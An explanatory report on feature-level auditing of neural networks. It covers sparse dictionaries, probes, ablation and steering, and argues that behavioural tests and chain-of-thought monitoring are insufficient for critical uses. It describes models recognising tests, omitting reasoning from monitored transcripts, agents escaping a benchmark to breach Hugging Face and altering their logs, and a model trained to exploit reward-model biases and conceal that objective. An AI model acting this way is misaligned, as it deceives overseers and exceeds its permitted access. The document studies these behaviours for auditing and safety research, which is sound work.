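# Auditing and editing neural networks at the feature level before high-stakes deployment

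## What is a feature, and how is it read or changed?

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training. Engineers choose its structure and data, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows or can simply read them off the weights. Feature-level auditing is an attempt to find those rules by studying the network's internal activity. The auditor records this activity while the network runs, looks for patterns that stand for something a person can name (a disease, a demographic group, an intention), and tests how each pattern affects the output. Feature-level editing changes the patterns, or the weights behind them, to remove a fault. Together, auditing and editing might give auditors, regulators and users grounds for trusting a model before a hospital,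 bank or government relies on it.

The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its roots to 1980s work on how a network can spread one concept over many units. In the 2010s, researchers found units in the early layers of image networks that responded to edges, and units in deeper layers that responded to more complex patterns. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from language models with billions of weights.

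### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. An *activation*, written h, is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Its length, d, is several thousand in a large model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does two things to an activation. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token on its own. Both blocks add their results to what was already there:

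h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The activation at layer 20 is the starting list of numbers plus everything the blocks in the first 20 layers have added to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because the network works by adding lists, an auditor can also add or subtract one, and the later layers will process the result as they would any other activation.

Neurons sit inside the MLP block. The block multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to length d. A *neuron* is one position in the longer list. The classic function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the division into neurons is built into the network's computation. The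 residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because the network would compute the same thing if they were all rotated and the neighbouring weights adjusted to match.

Early researchers who tried to audit networks neuron by neuron kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a neuron in a diagnostic model behaved like that, an auditor who saw it fire on a patient's record would not know which of its meanings applied.

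### Concepts as directions

The usual response is to stop looking at single neurons and look at combinations of them. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that is, to a fixed list φ of d numbers. To measure how strongly the concept is present, multiply each entry of φ by the matching entry of h and add up the products. This sum is the dot product, φ·h. On the strong version of the hypothesis every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

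h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each α gives the strength of one concept on the current input. A neuron that stood for exactly one concept would be the special case in which the direction runs along a single axis. The weak version claims only that some concepts work this way, and it has much the better support. Simple classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction often changes behaviour as the hypothesis predicts. But researchers have also found concepts that occupy curved surfaces or several dimensions at once, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

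A space of d dimensions holds only d directions that are all at right angles to one another, but a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts by letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, set out the geometry that makes this possible. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so a strong reading on one produces faint readings on the others. If features are sparse, meaning that most concepts are absent from most inputs, this interference seldom does harm and the added capacity outweighs it.

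Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features are each present on a fraction p of inputs, independently, with value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. One way to recover them is to read a positive h as the first feature, a negative h as the second, and zero as neither. This is right whenever at most one feature is present, and wrong when both are, because they cancel and h is zero. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, both are present on only one input in 10,000, and this method recovers about 99% of the variation in each. A linear method, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. The features someone can find in an activation therefore depend on the reading method as well as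 on the network.

The superposition hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has established it for large language models. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it, because they can occur even when there are as many neurons as features. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Some researchers accept superposition in one part of the network and doubt it in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

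### The dictionary

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list. Nobody hands the auditor the list, so it has to come from the data. The standard tool is a *dictionary*, or sparse autoencoder: a second model, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a code z, with one number per entry in the list:

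z = ReLU(Eh + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. Most of the numbers in z should be zero, which makes it a sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

ĥ = Dz

The columns of the matrix D are the feature directions, and z gives the strength of each. There are more features than dimensions in the activation, commonly four to eight times as many for the middle layers of a model.

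Training runs a large body of text through the network, collects the activations at one chosen place, and adjusts E, b and D to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the squared length of the *reconstruction error*, h − ĥ, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second term penalises codes that use many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Penalising the number of nonzero entries would be more direct, but that number stays flat under small adjustments, so it gives training no gradient to follow. The columns of D also need a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, halving every number in the code and doubling every column would lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation or making the code sparser.

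The penalty makes the dictionary underestimate every feature's strength by the same amount, an effect called shrinkage. For an activation that consists of one feature at strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. One popular remedy replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest entries of Eh + b and sets the rest to zero. Values of k between about 32 and 150 are common. The rule fixes the sparsity directly and leaves the remaining strengths unchanged, but it allows a simple input as many features as a complicated one. A variant avoids this by fixing the total number of features across a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input.

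To judge a finished dictionary, researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than answering h̄ every time. A second check puts ĥ in place of h inside the running network and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. The two can disagree, since a small error in the wrong direction may matter more to the output than a large one elsewhere.

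Researchers disagree about whether an auditor needs a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the network's own neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as a dictionary, and Cammarata argues that networks are legible as they stand. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that within each family, larger models need more neurons per token.

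### Three directions in a plane

An example small enough to check by hand shows how the dictionary works and how it goes wrong. Shi and colleagues use it, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example, with the directions standing for red, green and blue.

Let activations have just two numbers, and put three directions of length 1 in the plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

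w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5, and the dot product of each with itself is 1. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero, which gives the code. The decoder sums the directions, each weighted by its value in the code.

If the activation is 2 along the first direction, h = 2w₁, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The encoder sets the two negative values, which are interference, to zero and gives the code (2, 0, 0). This code is exactly right, and the same holds at any strength and for any of the three directions. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without loss, as long as only one is active at a time.

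If the first two features appear together at strength 1 each, then h = w₁ + w₂. The first dot product is 1 from the feature itself plus −0.5 from its neighbour, or 0.5. The second is also 0.5, and the third is −1, which becomes 0 in the code. The code is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0). It has the right features active at half their strength, so the rebuilt activation has the right direction but half the correct length.

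| True strengths | Dot products | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | exact |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | half the length |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | exact, because h is zero |
| (1, ⅔, ⅔) | ⅓, −⅙, −⅙ | (⅓, 0, 0) | exact |

The encoder causes the failure in the second row. The activation still contains the information. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if at most two features can be present and none can be negative, each point in the plane has only one possible recipe, so a method that searched for it would return (1, 1, 0). Retraining the encoder would not help. Its first entry would have to return 1 for w₁ alone, for w₁ + w₂ and for w₁ + w₃, so w₂ and w₃ would each have to contribute nothing to that entry. But w₁ is the negative of w₂ + w₃, so it would contribute nothing either, and the entry would return 1 for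 every input, including those without the first feature. Dictionaries still use this kind of encoder because searching for the best recipe separately for each activation is too slow at the scale of a language model.

No reader can recover the features in the last two rows. Three features at equal strength cancel to zero, which gives the same activation as having no features at all. In the colour version, a medium salmon with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔) lands on the same point as a dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0). The dictionary decodes this point as dark red and reproduces the activation perfectly, even if the input was salmon. A dictionary can therefore have a low reconstruction error and still describe the input wrongly.

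The average can also mislead when errors are concentrated in one kind of input. For example, suppose we have six activations, made up of each direction alone at strength 1 and each pair of directions together, both at strength 1. All six have length 1, and their mean is zero. The dictionary reproduces the first three exactly but rebuilds the others at half their length, so each of those has a squared error of 0.5², or 0.25. The fraction of variance unexplained is 0.75 ÷ 6, or 12.5%, which may seem tolerable even though the dictionary incorrectly reconstructs every input that combines two features. An auditor may care most about these combinations, such as a diagnosis and a demographic group.

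In a real network the overlaps are far smaller than 0.5, but there are many more of them, and they add up to background noise. A slightly negative offset b reduces this noise by pushing weak readings below zero, which ReLU then sets to zero. A bigger difference from the toy case is that nobody knows the true strengths in the table's first column, so an auditor has only the other three columns.

### Where labels come from

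Training a dictionary yields thousands or millions of numbered entries, each with a direction and a record of the inputs that activated it. The entries have no names, so researchers collect texts that activate an entry strongly, ask a language model what the texts have in common, and use the answer as the entry's *label*.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful way to label features. For each feature, the model that writes the label receives up to ten of the texts that activate it most, plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. Each text consists of the token where the feature activates and up to 32 tokens before it. Sampling from each quarter helps because a feature may activate most strongly on one narrow topic and more weakly on a much wider one, which a label based only on the top ten texts would miss.

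A second language model then tests the label by predicting whether the feature is active in an excerpt, using only the label and the excerpt. The test uses up to 50 excerpts where the feature is active and 50 random ones where it is not, all from articles that were not used for labelling. A harder version takes the inactive excerpts from places where a feature with a similar direction is active, so that a label such as "medical text" will not pass if the feature tracks only one disease. The score is the probability that the second model ranks a randomly chosen active excerpt above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write labels and test the other's.

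Such a test is useful, but it covers only the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the output. Neurons are labelled by much the same method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the output towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when that neuron activates does not mention John.

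### Probes, ablation and steering

A dictionary starts from the network and asks what is there. An auditor often comes with a particular concept in mind and wants to know whether the network represents it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe these as two separate approaches, one that finds roles for a network's components and one that finds components for a given role. The basic tool of the second is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples to detect one property:

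ŷ = g(w·h + b)

The weights w and the offset b come from training, and g converts the result into a prediction such as "yes" with 90% probability. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they can rely on something that only correlates with the property, and a flexible enough probe can memorise noise. One safeguard is to train a second probe on the same activations with random labels and count only the real probe's improvement over it. A poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the information is missing. In the case of two features in one number, a linear probe can't exceed 50% accuracy even though almost all the information is there.

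The other two tools change the activation. *Ablation* removes a feature to see what changes. With a dictionary, the auditor subtracts the feature's contribution and leaves everything else, including the reconstruction error, in place:

h̃ = h − zᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and zᵢ its strength in the code. With a probe, the auditor removes whatever part of h lies along w. Some researchers set the feature to its average value instead of zero, on the view that total absence may be as unnatural for the network as an extreme.

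Errors in the dictionary carry over to ablation. In the earlier example, the encoder gave h = w₁ + w₂ the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). Ablating the first feature subtracts 0.5w₁ and leaves 0.5w₁ + w₂, so half of the feature is still in the activation. But the encoder now returns (0, 0.75, 0), so the first feature appears to be gone and the second appears to have grown. An auditor who checked the result with the same dictionary would wrongly conclude that the removal was complete.

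*Steering* works in the opposite direction. It changes the model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and can be negative. The direction v can be a column of the dictionary, the weights of a probe, or the difference between two average activations. For example, to steer a model's tendency to refuse requests, one can average its activations over prompts it refuses and subtract the average over similar prompts it answers. Steering and ablation both change activations during a run but not the model's weights, and methods that rewrite the weights raise other problems.

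### Accompanying a behaviour and causing it

Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and a probe can tell an applicant's sex from the activations almost every time. That is a reason to look further, but it doesn't yet show that sex affects the ranking. Networks contain a lot of information that later layers never use, and names, pronouns and career gaps in a CV make sex easy to represent whether or not the ranking depends on it. Similarly, a dictionary feature labelled "female applicant" could correlate with the rankings without affecting them. To find out whether it affects them, the auditor has to change the feature and see if the rankings change.

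Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A good label for a dictionary entry establishes only the first condition. To test the second, they suggest checking that ablating the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, that activating it alone produces the concept, and that these changes affect only that concept. In the hiring case, ablating the feature should change the rankings of women if the model relies on it, but should not change, for example, how much weight the model gives to a degree.

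Neither ablation nor steering is enough on its own to establish whether a feature normally causes a behaviour. If the rankings change when the auditor ablates the feature, that is good evidence that the feature is a cause, provided the ablation did not disturb anything else. If they don't change, the model may not use the feature, or it may hold the same information elsewhere and use that instead. Steering has the reverse weakness, because a strong enough push can produce a behaviour by a route that the network never takes on ordinary inputs. Successful steering therefore shows that the direction can drive the behaviour, but not whether it normally does.

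Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, a useful corrective to loose talk of having "found" a concept in a model. At the lowest level, some method can extract a trace of the feature from the activations. A successful probe supports a claim at the first or second level. Ablation and steering belong to the fifth, where changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The sixth requires a feature-based account to predict the results of interventions not used to build it.

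## Why is testing a model's behaviour not enough for critical uses?

The usual way to check a model before release is to run it on many inputs and inspect the outputs, without looking at the activations. Such black-box testing needs no theory of how the network works, and for most purposes it does the job. The argument for looking inside concerns uses in which even a rare failure could do serious harm:

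1. Before a critical use, people need to know that a model lacks certain faults, and a good average score doesn't tell them that.
2. Tests limit the failure rate only if real use resembles the tests and the model behaves the same way in both.
3. A model with a hidden objective, a goal it pursues but does not reveal when asked, could pass every test and misbehave later.
4. The reasoning that a model writes down is not a reliable enough record of what it computes to expose such a goal.
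5. The activations contain evidence that neither the outputs nor the written reasoning provide.
6. Therefore, auditors should examine the activations too.

Most of the disagreement is about how much the evidence in the activations is worth, especially when an auditor finds nothing wrong.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

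(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 random trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

That result is strong enough for many uses. But at that failure rate, a system handling a million cases a day could still fail on 300 of them. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

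The calculation also holds only if the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in real use. Suppose a diagnostic model misreads every patient with a certain combination of conditions, and one in 10,000 patients in the test mix has it. The model's failure rate on that mix is 0.01%, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 trials include no such patient. At a specialist clinic where one in 100 patients has the combination, the model would fail 1% of the time, more than 30 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Testers can collect more cases from groups they know are scarce and test each group separately, but they can't do this for a difference that nobody has thought of.

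### When the model recognises a test

More trials don't help if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves well only in the tests. One can write the effect of a clean record as a change in the odds that the model has a hidden objective:

odds after = odds before × P(clean record, given a hidden objective) ÷ P(clean record, given none)

If a model with a hidden objective would pass every test, and a model without one would too, then passing gives an auditor almost no evidence about which kind of model it is. An auditor who initially put the chance of a hidden objective at 10% should still put it at about 10% after a million passed tests.

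Real models won't recognise every test. If a model recognises 99% of them and misbehaves in the rest, its chance of passing all 10,000 trials is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero. Large-scale testing can therefore catch a model that recognises tests imperfectly. It is less likely to catch a cautious model that misbehaves only on strong evidence that the situation is real. Such a model could mistake many tests for real use and still pass them, because it behaves well whenever it is in doubt. It might wait for access that no tester would grant, such as control of a live payment system.

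Anthropic has checked whether its models internally recognise tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The direction matters because a model that takes a situation for a test might be more careful than usual, or might be reckless if nothing real seems to be at stake.

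The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, though none of this shows that current models have hidden objectives.

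### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model stays within limits on demographic bias, is robust to specified disturbances, or has a particular capability. They consider it insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides such a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it.

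Behavioural tests are generally adequate for less critical uses, though not quite sufficient even there. A bias test, for example, still depends on test applicants who resemble the real ones. In a capability test, one success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that it held back.

Laws and guidelines call for evidence that presumes a certain level of access to a model, but independent verifiers can often get only a lower level. Seth and Sankarapu call this difference the *audit gap*. They reviewed 21 governance instruments, 17 from 13 jurisdictions after 2019 and four as comparisons. They examined seven closely, and each included claims that verifiers didn't have enough access to check. California's SB-53 came out worst because it covers claims about catastrophic risk that can't be checked with the access verifiers have. Singapore's AI Verify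 came out best because behavioural tests can check many of its claims.

The review is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is in any one country. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also had to judge how much access a verifier should be able to expect.

One objection to their position is that regulators certify aircraft and medical devices without proof that every fault is absent. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. These products also behave the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Another objection comes from AI control, a research programme that assumes a model may be misaligned and restricts what it can do. Restrictions can limit the harm even if every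 attempt to detect misalignment fails, but they work only while they hold, and they don't show whether the model has a misaligned objective.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that internal evidence is necessary, but concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own. They acknowledge the risk that regulators would replace one weak assurance with another, since a probe's result can be reproducible without reflecting the mechanism that matters. They therefore propose a voluntary pilot that combines a probe, an intervention on the activations, and a comparison of the model before and after training. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims.

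### Written reasoning as evidence

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A second model can read this reasoning for signs of bad intent, and might catch a model that behaved well only because it recognised a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, described this kind of monitoring as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity. *Monitoring Monitorability* later showed that reading the reasoning works better than watching a model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

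Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gave two reasons why written reasoning was so informative. Transformers had to write out intermediate steps on hard problems because of the limits of their architecture, and they were bad at leaving information out even when told to. Both reasons weakened during 2026.

AISI tested how well models can solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition mathematics is quite different from plotting against an operator. Still, a model that can solve such problems without writing could probably do a fair amount of other reasoning in its activations too.

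In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was still reassuring about models' ability to leave things out. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content on request, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

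OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

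AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include actions, outputs and anything else available. AISI names critical national infrastructure and financial services among the settings where monitorability matters most, because an agent with more access can do more harm when it goes wrong. Under this definition, a system could remain monitorable despite a decline in written reasoning, but only if other evidence made up for it.

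The decline may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra round of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a frontier model.

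An incident in July 2026 shows both the value of written reasoning and the trouble with relying on it. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, and would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been. James Henry, a computer science student who writes about interpretability, reviewed the investigators' reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). He writes that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. None of the reports mentions anyone reading the model's activations. The altered transcripts are a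 reason to want this second source of evidence, though Henry acknowledges that the tools for reading such a long and complicated episode are at an early stage.

### What it means to find nothing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for that second source in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that opacity keeps AI systems out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set the limits on their behaviour. The argument appeals to the intuition that faking internal activity seems much harder for a deceptive model than saying what people want to hear.

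Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that this view holds behavioural tests to a standard that internal methods also fail to meet. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't hiding anything. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to show that they hadn't missed it, and Nanda asks whether that would mean understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the network.

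One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they address. A dictionary's low reconstruction error does not prove that researchers understand the model either, as the salmon input decoded as dark red showed.

Nanda's conclusion is lopsided. He is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little", in words that Henry quotes in *Whatever the Odds* (2026). The odds formula shows when this is right. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that each method raises a false alarm on 1% of models without one:

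| Method | Chance of detecting a hidden objective | Probability if it finds nothing | Probability if it finds something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model always recognises | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak internal audit | 50% | 5% | 85% |
| Strong internal audit | 95% | 0.6% | 91% |

Even the weak audit is very informative when it finds something, but finding nothing only halves the probability. A clean result from the strong audit would be reassuring, but nobody knows which row describes a real audit. Researchers can measure how often a method finds objectives they planted in test models, but an objective that arose by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

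Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate, which appears to match the bottom row of the table. When a reader raised a similar figure, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models. Laboratory detection rates are probably best treated as upper estimates.

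Nanda also thinks behavioural methods have more room to improve than their critics believe. Testers can edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it is not being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or give the model tempting opportunities to misbehave. He does not expect either these methods or interpretability to be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people. In an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he doesn't think anything else could guarantee the absence of deception either.

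He still wants auditors to use internal evidence, because it can fail in different cases from behavioural evidence. If tests and an internal audit each miss half of all hidden objectives, and their misses are independent, together they miss only a quarter. If they miss the same ones, the audit adds nothing. Some independence is plausible, since a model that passes a test by recognising it must compute internally that it is being tested, and an auditor may be able to detect that.

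Developers already combine several kinds of evidence to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about as very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Risk estimates can also change quickly. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from very low to low (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026).

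### Which claims an internal audit can support

An internal audit is most useful for showing that a particular fault exists. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can change it, see how the model's behaviour changes, and search for ordinary inputs that activate it. If the search succeeds, anyone can reproduce the failure without access to the activations. This matters because evidence from activations alone may not persuade other people, as one researcher commented under Nanda's post.

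Internal evidence can also show how far to trust a behavioural test. If the activations indicate that a model treated a safety test as a test, and that this affected its choices, the auditor should give a good score less weight. If they show no sign of this, the score deserves somewhat more weight, but how much more depends on how often the method would detect it.

It is easier to show that a model lacks one specific fault than to rule out a broad class of them. A hospital might want to know whether a model's triage decisions depend on a patient's ethnicity. Researchers can train versions of the model with this fault, measure how often the audit catches it, and run ordinary behavioural tests alongside. If the hospital's model then shows no sign of the fault, they can judge, though imperfectly, how strong that evidence is. They can't do the same for the claim that a model has no hidden objectives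 at all, because they have no list of possible objectives to plant and look for. An audit can lower the probability that a hidden objective exists, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

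## How does an auditor trace a hidden fault through features?

Suppose a chatbot adds chocolate to an omelette recipe and, when the user asks why, gives a vague answer about depth of flavour. This example is adapted from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which summarises an exercise where four teams audited a test model, meaning one that researchers had deliberately trained to have a known fault. The fault was a hidden objective, and adding chocolate was one of its symptoms. An auditor with a dictionary of the model's features can try to trace such a symptom back to its cause.

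### From symptom to cause

The auditor first chooses inputs. The omelette recipe is an obvious choice, since the model misbehaves while writing it. Another is a sentence that describes the suspicion, such as "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors". Ordinary conversations are also worth trying, in case the activations always contain something about the model's own role.

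Next, the auditor runs the model on these inputs and passes the activations through the dictionary. Each token has its own set of active features, so even a short recipe produces a long list. The auditor can rank features by their strength at one token or by their total strength over the whole text. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the full paper on the exercise, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues found that adding up the strengths generally worked better, especially when they didn't know which token mattered.

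Most of the features at the top of the list will concern eggs and cooking. The auditor looks for one that is unrelated to cooking and reads the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts discuss errors in how AI answers are scored, the auditor can hypothesize that the model adds chocolate because it has learned that chocolate earns a high score.

At this point the auditor has shown only that the feature is correlated with the behaviour. To find out whether it is a cause, the auditor ablates or steers it and checks whether the chocolate disappears or returns. The auditor can also test the hypothesis with new prompts. If the model is optimising for high scores, a prompt saying that scorers also like code blocks should make it use more of them. A model that has only learned to add chocolate shouldn't respond to that prompt.

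Finally, the auditor looks for the cause in the training data. If the texts that activate the feature come from that data, they may include the documents that caused the fault. Marks and colleagues describe this as a two-step trace, from the behaviour to a feature and then from the feature to the documents.

### How Anthropic planted the objective

Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that has learned about these mistakes could exploit them.

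Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, preferring an unidiomatic way of naming variables in Python, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written abstracts, memos and chat logs that presented these biases as the findings of a nonexistent Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47.

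The researchers held back five of the 52 biases to check whether the model had learned an objective or just 47 separate habits. The biases have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly have them. After training, the model exploited the five much more often than before, although no training example had rewarded it for doing so.

The model also exploited biases that it first read about in the prompt. In this test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of them about a newly discovered reward-model bias, and a question about a different article. To check that the model wasn't following every preference it read about, the researchers also ran versions about the preferences of four other groups, such as mathematicians, and measured how much more often it followed those of reward models. The difference was near zero before the last rounds of training and rose during them.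 Models that weren't trained on the fictional documents exploited the biases much less.

At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore included a bias according to which reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge such errors. During reinforcement learning, they also used prompts designed to extract a confession. The finished model generally hid its objective.

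### The four teams

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about 450 of 4.5 million text sequences were fictional documents. They also received examples from the later rounds of training, excluding the attempts to extract confessions. Marks and colleagues asked one of these teams not to use dictionaries, and in practice it only prompted the model and searched the data. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model through an API.

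To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the biases and explain one of the five held-back behaviours, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The table shows how long teams took to discover that the model knew about the fictional biases. Finding the full list was easy after that.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
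|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, dictionaries | A feature active on a sentence about concerning behaviours | 1.5 | 1.5 |
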